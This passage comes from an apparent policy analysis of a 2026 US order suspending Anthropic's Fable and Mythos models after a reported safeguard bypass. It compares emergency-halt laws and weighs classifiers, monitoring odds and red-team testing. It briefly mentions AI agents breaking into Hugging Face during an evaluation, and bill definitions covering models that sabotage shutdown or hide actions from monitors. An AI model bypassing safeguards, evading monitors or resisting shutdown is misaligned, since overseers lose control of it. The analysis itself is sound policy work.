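A plaintiff can continue a lawsuit over an action the government has reversed if the government might repeat it. The judges in *U.S. Ordnance* saw no reasonable expectation of a repeat. Legion could have argued that Lutnick had reserved the power to reimpose the controls. It could also have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man's lawsuit to continue after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Legion had little reason to pay for that argument once its developers were working again.

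The Pentagon rulings do not settle what process an emergency order requires either. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation before it. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its advocacy.

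Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the majority excused the lack of earlier process because that process "would not have affected" the decision. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

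If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, Commerce could argue that the talks after 12 June gave Anthropic all the process it was due. Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day, according to a person close to the company cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under Lin's reasoning, Commerce would first have to show why it could not have given written notice before acting. Even if Anthropic had won on procedure, the models might not have been restored, because Lin's ruling cites cases in which courts found the procedure faulty but left the government's designation in force while officials redid the process.

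### Grounding an aircraft and suspending a drug

US law already gives officials emergency powers to halt a widely used product. The aircraft and drug statutes both let them act before a hearing but require a proceeding afterward.

| | Aircraft (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)) | Drugs (21 U.S.C. 355(e)) | The June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency in air safety that requires immediate action | An imminent hazard to public health | An unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use |
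| Who decides | The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The health secretary, who may not delegate the decision | The Commerce Secretary |
| Notice | Not required beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards | A letter with immediate effect |
| What follows | The FAA must begin a proceeding at once and give it priority | The maker can have an expedited hearing | No required hearing |

The FAA used its power on 13 March 2019, three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed. The two crashes had killed 346 people. The agency barred American operators from flying the aircraft, and all operators from flying it in US airspace, but let planes already in the air finish their flights. It had not determined the cause, but it published its reasons for acting, citing wreckage and satellite tracking that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. An airline could have challenged the order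 in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The FAA's power to suspend one company's operating certificate is closer to an order against a single developer. The company has 48 hours to dispute that an emergency exists. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must decide that question within five days and rule on the merits within 60 days of the company's appeal. On that timetable, an outside body would have decided by 19 June whether Fable posed an emergency.

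Health secretaries have rarely used the drug power. In the best-known case, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, in 1977. He gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments. Even an order based on an "imminent" hazard can therefore allow time for an orderly withdrawal when stopping suddenly would also hurt people.

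These powers depend on regulators who know the product. The FAA certifies an aircraft before it flies and receives data from operators and accident investigators. The Food and Drug Administration holds the trial results for every drug it has approved and collects reports of side effects. CAISI tests models only by agreement with developers, and no agency had to approve Fable before its release. Copying the aviation statute would give officials the power to suspend a model without the information they need to use that power well.

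An expert regulator can still be slow or use poor judgement. The FAA had itself certified the 737 MAX, and Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the plane, two days after China's. An AI regulator that had cleared a model might be just as slow to admit its mistake.

The danger also differs from the one that grounded the 737 MAX. That aircraft had a design flaw its competitors did not share, so the FAA did not have to explain why other models kept flying. Narrow bypasses exist in every frontier model, so an official has to show why one of them is worse. The FAA also acted after two crashes, whereas no public account describes anyone using Amazon's technique to cause harm. When the FAA published its reasons, pilots and airlines learned what to watch for, and publication did not make the fault more dangerous. Attackers would learn from a detailed public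 order about a bypass, so the first full review would have to take place in private, before people with the technical skill to repeat the test.

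## Lesser measures and the conditions for restoring access

Officials could have responded to Amazon's report without affecting most people's access to Fable. CNAS, which wants the government to match its response to the severity of a bypass, lists four steps that change a model or who can use it: patching the bypass, fixing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off the public. The table divides this range into more steps, from mildest to strongest, and roughly estimates how fast each one is.

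| Response | Bypass it suits | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice with a repair deadline | Minor or narrow, and known to few people | Hours to send, but it protects nobody until the repair is ready | The developer disputes the finding or misses the deadline |
| Targeted classifier update | Narrow, with a recognisable pattern | Days to weeks | Attackers reword the technique, and the filter blocks harmless requests |
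| Diverting risky requests to a weaker model | Any whose dangerous output the weaker model cannot match | Hours, if the developer only widens an existing filter | The classifier misses the request |
| Closer monitoring and account bans | One that takes many attempts | Hours or days after misuse begins | One answer does the damage, or banned users open new accounts |
| Limits on certain users or functions | Broad within one area, such as exploit writing | Hours for a function, weeks for identity checks | Attackers borrow an account or use another function |
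| Access for vetted organisations only | Severe or universal, with no quick repair | Days, if a list of organisations exists | A partner leaks access, and everyone else loses the model |
| Full halt | Severe, and in use or about to be | Hours | Attackers switch to other tools, and defenders lose theirs |

Private notice can work even for serious findings. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have privately reported universal bypasses to Anthropic, including some that split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments, and the company used them to improve its filters. Software companies have long handled flaws this way, and the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* explores adapting the practice to AI safeguards.

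The deadline has to be realistic, though. According to security experts cited by The Irish Times, fixing a fault like Fable's takes weeks of research, and new bypasses may still appear afterwards. People close to Anthropic say the company had 90 minutes, which was enough time to switch Fable off but not to repair it. A more useful notice would have allowed a few hours for a crude stopgap and a few weeks for a proper repair.

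The obvious stopgap was to divert more requests to Opus 4.8, since Fable already passed flagged requests to it. Anthropic could probably have widened the filter within hours to catch nearly every request to review or repair code, though this would have made Fable a poor programming tool for a while. Users could still have gotten the answers in question, because Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report, but they would have lost access to much of the Mythos-level ability that officials feared.

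Anthropic had already taken a similar approach to biology. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the rest of the model, then spent weeks training the classifier to recognise harmless ones. Anthropic reported that an update on 7 August cut biology diversions by about 85 per cent in its own tests.

Monitoring works better the more attempts an attack takes. If each session has a 10 per cent chance of alerting staff, an attacker escapes notice 90 per cent of the time when the attack takes one session, but only about 1.5 per cent of the time when it takes forty (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). OpenAI also tries to stop attackers who need only one answer. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its system can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and withhold it before the user sees it.

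Limiting what Fable could do would have suited the British institute's bypass, which became more worrying once the model would carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic could have let Fable discuss code but not run commands on its own. The company has since used the same idea to widen access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that business customers outside the programme that vets organisations for the full model can still use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product.

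A full halt would be reasonable if criminals were using a single prompt to shut down hospitals, because officials could not wait three weeks for a classifier. CNAS also proposes that the government help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would protect them against attackers who used other tools.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Lutnick's order limited only foreign users, but it led to a full halt because Anthropic could not identify those users, and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

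The company had some means of checking identity. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* describes checks, run by Persona, in which some users upload a passport or driving licence and take a live selfie. An Anthropic engineer said the checks applied to a small subset of users and were unrelated to the Fable or Mythos releases. They would not have been enough anyway, because in most states a driving licence does not show citizenship, and foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one.

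A partial halt would have required users to prove their legal status with a document such as a US passport, a naturalisation certificate or a green card. A green card would be enough because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the export rules. Anthropic would also have had to match each document to a face, catch people who lent out their accounts, and decide who should hold an enormous number of scans. Under Anthropic's existing scheme, Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic looks at the records only when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

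Verifying the citizenship of account holders would still have missed many users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests also reach a model through other companies' software, internal tools and automated agents. Suppose an American firm builds a staff-scheduling app on Fable and sells it to a hospital in Ohio. Anthropic sees requests from one American customer, but the nurse typing them may be a citizen of the Philippines. To obey the order, Anthropic would have had to make the app's developer check the citizenship of staff at every hospital that used it.

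Location is easier to check than nationality. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic says it already blocks access from inside China. If Lutnick had barred only use from the few countries named in the military-intelligence rule, the company could probably have complied that evening, though some users would have disguised their location. But a location filter could not satisfy an order that also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Canadians.

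### How access came back

Officials gave conflicting accounts of what would end the order. On 12 June, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). The next day, David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the bypass. Later press accounts said the administration was demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. Of these three conditions, patching the bypass was the only one Anthropic could meet.

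Lutnick restored the less restricted model, Mythos 5, first. In his letter of 26 June, quoted by Axios, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for releasing it to the approved organisations. Listing organisations avoided the nationality problem, because an approved company could let all its staff use the model. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

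Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model. But Anthropic had vetted its Glasswing partners before the order, so Lutnick could have exempted many of them on 12 June. What changed in the following two weeks is unclear. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps Anthropic had taken to satisfy the government (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). They report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

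On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Brown. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that the letter attributes to Anthropic: to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell officials about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but did not define the change in circumstances that would justify doing so, or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

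Anthropic published a more detailed list of four commitments the same day:

1. Government partners can test its most advanced models, and their safeguards, before release.
2. Anthropic will investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

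The promise to notify officials is the most relevant to what went wrong in June. If it had been in force, Anthropic might have told officials about Amazon's finding and given them test results. Instead, they heard about it from Amazon's chief executive during a call about something else. The other three promises mainly concern future models, and none of the four is evidence of how safe Fable was on 30 June.

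Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by Fox Business. US law did not require anyone to approve a new model.

### What the 99 per cent figure measures

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure or the code it used. The company says that when the technique gets through, Fable may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

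Even a 1 per cent failure rate could matter if attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one in 100 attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts with the same technique would not be independent, and a long run of blocked requests should draw attention to the account.

The bigger omission is that Anthropic gave no success rate for any technique other than Amazon's. An attacker who learns that the classifier catches "fix this code" can instead ask for tests or for a translation into another programming language. Anthropic told users that the new classifiers would block "more cybersecurity tasks", so the repair probably covered more than the one technique. CAISI also gave no figures with its favourable verdict.

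The 99 per cent figure also leaves out the harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Suppose Fable receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use Amazon's technique. If the new classifier blocks 99 of those but raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1 to 3 per cent, it would block about 20,000 more harmless requests a day.

Anthropic has not published the real numbers. Within days of Fable's return, users complained that it performed worse, restricted coding tasks more and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In early tests, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, Pogorelec reports, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the blocks in July resulted from a quick repair and were not necessary for safety.

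### What evidence should end a suspension

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

The simplest test is whether the reported bypass still works. Fable passed this test by 30 June, according to Anthropic's figures. But a developer could also pass with a filter that recognised little more than the report's wording. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce an attack and its variants, and testers could write those variants without showing them to the developer. If the classifier blocked all 300 variants in a random sample, officials could be about 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of variants of that kind (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody has published such a result for Fable.

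A more demanding condition would require independent testers to find nothing worse in a set period. The result depends on how much work they do. A team that finds a serious bypass once in every 20 days of work, on average, will find nothing in five days about 78 per cent of the time, but nothing in 60 days only about 5 per cent of the time. With unlimited time, testers would probably keep every frontier model offline, since the British institute eventually found a universal bypass for every system it tested. Officials would therefore have to set the number of hours, and the severity that counts as a failure, before testing begins.

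Fable's record on this test is mixed. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a private bug bounty drew 2,000 submissions before launch and produced no bypass. Another tester tried 30 publicly known techniques on the final version, and Fable did not comply with any one-off request for help with an attack. But the British institute's results from the same version already look worse than Amazon's finding. The institute cautioned that it had limited time and that the speed of its success did not measure how robust Fable was compared with other models.

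There is no public account of how long CAISI tested the repaired safeguards or what it found. A full halt also makes testing harder, because most outside researchers cannot probe an offline model. Anthropic's bounty programme for bypasses of Fable could accept findings on the repaired version only after the model returned. Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass in Fable 5.1. This is closer to a usable standard because it specifies a severity level, but Anthropic was reporting on its own model.

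Officials could instead ask whether the remaining risk is higher than that of comparable models on the market. Anthropic claimed on 12 June that its layers of defence already brought Fable's risk down to that level. Its tests, which used easy flaws, showed that rivals could match what was in Amazon's report. If officials had accepted that evidence, they could have lifted the order the next morning. A fair comparison would give testers equal time to bypass each model and then compare the most dangerous output they obtained.

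The answer would also have changed within weeks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its next release, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing benchmark while producing about a third as much text. Once the public could use GPT-5.6, Fable would have looked less exceptional even if Anthropic had fixed nothing.

The right test depends on why officials halted the model. If they feared that people would repeat Amazon's technique, they could restore Fable once the classifier blocked that technique and a good sample of its variants. If they thought the technique showed that the safeguards were weak, they needed the timed search. If they feared that adversaries would gain abilities unavailable elsewhere, they needed the comparison with rivals. The June record meets the simplest test, according to Anthropic, and provides part of the comparison. Lutnick's stated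 reason for lifting the controls was a lower risk of diversion, which none of the three tests measures.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the government limited the release of another model without issuing an order. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The company had been showing the model to officials for a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The public got access on 9 July.

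Delaying a model's release does less damage than withdrawing it afterward, because customers have not yet built anything on it. Delay still does some harm, and OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the "long-term default".

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI nonetheless described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Some evidence supports this. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable went offline. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements, and Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

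Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the June order made the voluntary scheme coercive in practice, because developers now know that an order backed by criminal penalties may follow. The Information described a "new normal" for companies about to release advanced models. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible. He had discussed the model with Lutnick that same Wednesday, two days before the launch.

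OpenAI was willing to share the model with officials before Lutnick acted against Anthropic, but that does not show it would have let them approve its customers one by one. A request is voluntary in practice only if a company can refuse without expecting an order, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive one after officials said it had refused. The informal route also left customers with less recourse. Legion LegalTech could sue over Lutnick's letter, but a company missing from OpenAI's list of partners had no published government decision to challenge.

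## Laws and bills that would let a government suspend a model

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, no US statute set out when an official could halt an AI model, what evidence the official needed, or when the halt had to end. Three days later, Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Congress had not done so by early December. The European Union has had an enforceable power to withdraw models since 2 August, and three American proposals are detailed enough to apply to the case of Amazon's bypass.

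Perez finds that state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to stop a running system. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

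### One power in force and several proposals

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

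The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. Neither House bill relies on export law, so officials would not have to show, as they did in June, that a foreigner's use of a model is an export.

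Anthropic has drafted its own bill and confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and only a federal district judge in Washington could order the suspension, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, published by the law firm Baker Botts in November 2026, still described the text as an early, private draft.

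Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a broader power in an essay published two days before Lutnick's letter. He wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that third-party assessment showed "to present unacceptable risks", as quoted by Rozenshtein. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's policy framework, published at the time, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026). The October draft does not include AI that speeds up AI development among its grounds for suspension, and it sets a much stricter test than "unacceptable" risk.

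Three senators, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, have been negotiating another bill but have not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Cruz said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats, so the bill might not cover a bypass of cybersecurity safeguards. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled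 by 29 September.

The table compares the four powers whose main terms are known.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A halt is "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size, from one of three causes |
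| Who decides | The European Commission | The Homeland Security Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Proof | No set standard for a withdrawal | A determination, with no set standard | A preliminary determination at first, written findings later | Evidence that persuades the judge |
| Review | A hearing, normally beforehand, and the EU courts | A petition to the Secretary and an appeals court | A hearing inside Commerce, then a court once the order is final | The judge rules before the halt |
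| How it ends | No time limit, though binding commitments can close a case | No provision | After 45 or 90 days unless renewed, or once its stated conditions are met | Not described in published accounts |

### What would trigger a halt

The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred". The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a system causes a covered incident if it sabotages an order to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

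Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this exception might exclude the breach that became public two days before the bill was introduced, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

A bypass doesn't fit this list well because a bypassed model is doing what its user asked. A government lawyer could argue that the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which the bill classes as loss of control. But on that reading, any successful bypass outside testing would justify an order, limited only by the bill's requirement that the response be proportionate. The sponsors probably did not mean this, since their examples include a model that disables monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

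The bill may also fail to cover new models, because it applies to a company only if the technology brought in at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 was released in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading the bill would not have covered Anthropic for that model. Homeland Security could change this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

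The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before any harm occurs. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or certain crimes, or by evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk that exists today could count as imminent even if the disaster is years away.

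The bill would also change how officials measure capability gain, by excluding information that people can find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A flaw described in a public database would therefore not count, but an exploit that only AI models can write might count even if ten rival models could write it. This rule would keep each new release from lowering the measured danger of the next. It would also weaken Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same. Anthropic could still cite another clause, which covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and argue that help from a public model is publicly available. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

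Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below the draft's threshold. A loss of that size would fall below it even if it were certain. A 0.5 per cent chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage might qualify, although the expected damage is only $500 million.

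The EU's wording gives officials the most room. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk (one that stems from the most capable models and could spread widely) once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Withdrawal is a stronger measure, but Article 93 requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. However, EU law generally forbids officials to do more than their aim requires, so the Commission would need to explain why fixing the model was not enough.

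### Who decides, and on what proof

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order and then a final one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time for these steps. A final order requires written findings that state the facts and the main reasons.

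Either kind of order must describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the order, and identify any repair that would remove the risk. Published accounts of Lutnick's June letter mention none of these.

If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, staff must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes a final finding. Those methods could include a shared severity scale like Anthropic's CJS levels. But the assessment isn't required if the Secretary hasn't published any methods, which gives officials a reason not to publish them.

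The Secretary would not have to weigh the drawbacks of a halt. Section 8 omits the comparison between a model's expected benefits and its catastrophic risks that the bill uses elsewhere as a benchmark for outside auditors. It does allow partial orders, limited to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or to versions that lack a specified safeguard. In June, such an order could have let Fable stay online as long as it passed code-repair requests to Opus 4.8. Unlike section 8, the Kill Switch Act requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

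Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 72-hour rule for the auditors it would license, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

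A judge could act quickly, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But Commerce would have to assemble its evidence while the model stayed online, and the judge might have little technical help in assessing a bypass. The benefit is that someone outside the administration would see the evidence before millions of people lost access. In June, the judge would have seen both Amazon's report and Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5.

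Both proposals would also limit officials' ability to use other laws to get around these requirements. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick might still have been able to send his June letter under the Act, because the letter's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have replied that the real ground was the bypass, and could have cited David Sacks's public statement that the bypass let people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic's draft reportedly bars every other department from suspending a model, but it is unclear from published accounts whether Commerce itself could still use export controls.

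If Congress passed both House bills as written, they could conflict. After a serious incident, Homeland Security might want to shut down a model because it still posed a catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise a shutdown for that reason unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not.

### How long a developer would wait for review

The AI Act's hearing rules come from EU product-safety law. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first but must then hear the provider as soon as possible. A provider can take the Commission to the EU courts. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a withdrawal. If a provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

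Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to petition the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the bill had applied in June, Anthropic would have had a reply by 19 June at the latest, but from the department that issued the order. The bill does not explain how an order ends, so a company could repair its model and still have no right to switch it back on.

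The FRONTIER Act has much more detailed rules on how long an order lasts and when it must be lifted. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue another over the same conduct only if the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. If a developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must respond within 14 days.

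Review from outside the department would come late. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. At the hearing, the department must share all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Except on certain constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. The June controls ended after 18 days, and an order that short might have ended before Anthropic could get a judge to review it.

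The exception for constitutional claims is also narrow. It covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution, but does not clearly cover a claim that officials used a valid power to punish a company for its speech, as Anthropic alleged in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Like the aircraft and drug laws, the FRONTIER Act lets officials act before a hearing, but an airline can challenge an emergency grounding in court immediately.

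### The June bypass under each power

The Kill Switch Act would not have allowed the government to halt Fable, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model, it had not resisted its developer, and no public account describes any damage.

Anthropic's draft would almost certainly have led to the same result. Commerce would have had to show a judge an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, using a report that contained minor flaws and one exploit demonstration. Anthropic could have answered with its tests on eight other models. If Sacks was right that the bypass gave access to all of Mythos's capabilities, the government would have had a much stronger case, but it would have needed to demonstrate that access before the halt instead of afterwards, perhaps by using the technique on harder software.

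The FRONTIER Act might have allowed a provisional halt. Based on Sacks's account, Lutnick could have made a preliminary determination that Fable gave attackers a cyberweapon, and no court could have reviewed it in June. A final order would have been much harder to justify on the public evidence. Before acting, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a chance to repair the bypass or explain in writing why he could not. A record of that offer or his written explanation would have helped settle whether the company refused.

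The Commission could not have used Article 93 in June because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. If those powers had already applied, an ordinary response period of ten working days starting on 12 June would have ended on 26 June, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June. The Commission could probably have justified asking for that repair but not a withdrawal. Its request would also have covered only the EU market, so Anthropic could have complied by filtering users by location, without checking their nationality.

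None of the four powers fits the suspension of Mythos 5 well, because the bypass did not change who could use it.

### A critical flaw that nobody has attacked yet

A harder case shows more clearly how these powers differ. Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that makes a public model write a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used software component. The prompt works on nothing else, no other tool can find the flaw, and nobody has attacked it. The component's maintainers need ten days to release a patch.

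The FRONTIER Act covers this case fairly well, because the model is giving help, unavailable elsewhere, with a cyberweapon. The Act's "single incident" requirement could still be an obstacle. If one self-spreading program cost 10,000 companies $200,000 each, the damage would be $2 billion in one incident. If hundreds of gangs used the exploit separately, each attack might count as its own incident, and none would come near the $1 billion threshold. The Secretary would then have to argue that the shared flaw made the attacks a single incident.

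If the risk qualified, the Secretary could order the developer to block requests about that component until the patch was released. This would protect the vulnerable companies about as well as a full halt, since the prompt works only on that component. The programmers writing the patch could also keep using the model.

Anthropic's draft could cover the same risk, depending largely on what "imminent" means. If it means that the dangerous exploit is available now, Commerce should win. If it means that an attack is about to happen, Commerce would probably lose because it has no evidence of one.

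Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could do nothing for those ten days. Even if criminals then caused $100 million in damage, the department would have to argue that the harm came from the model's unintended conduct rather than from the people who used its exploit. The Commission would be better placed to act because it could treat the case as urgent and ask for a restriction before hearing the provider. It would still need to learn of the flaw and confirm it within days.

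| Power | The June bypass | One critical flaw, no attack yet |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A repair request at most | An urgent restriction, if the Commission can confirm the danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No halt | No halt |
| FRONTIER Act | A provisional halt on the government's account, none on Anthropic's | A halt or a narrower restriction, if one incident could cause over $1 billion in damage |
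| Anthropic's draft | Almost certainly no halt | A halt only if a judge finds the risk imminent and large enough |

### The dispute over high thresholds

Critics of Anthropic's draft object to its thresholds and its author. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* cites reporters who observed that 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is a high standard, and that the drafters would themselves be subject to the law. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials who had to prove a danger on that scale could lose days in court while attackers used a bypass. A month before the draft became public, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter urging the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI,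 2026).

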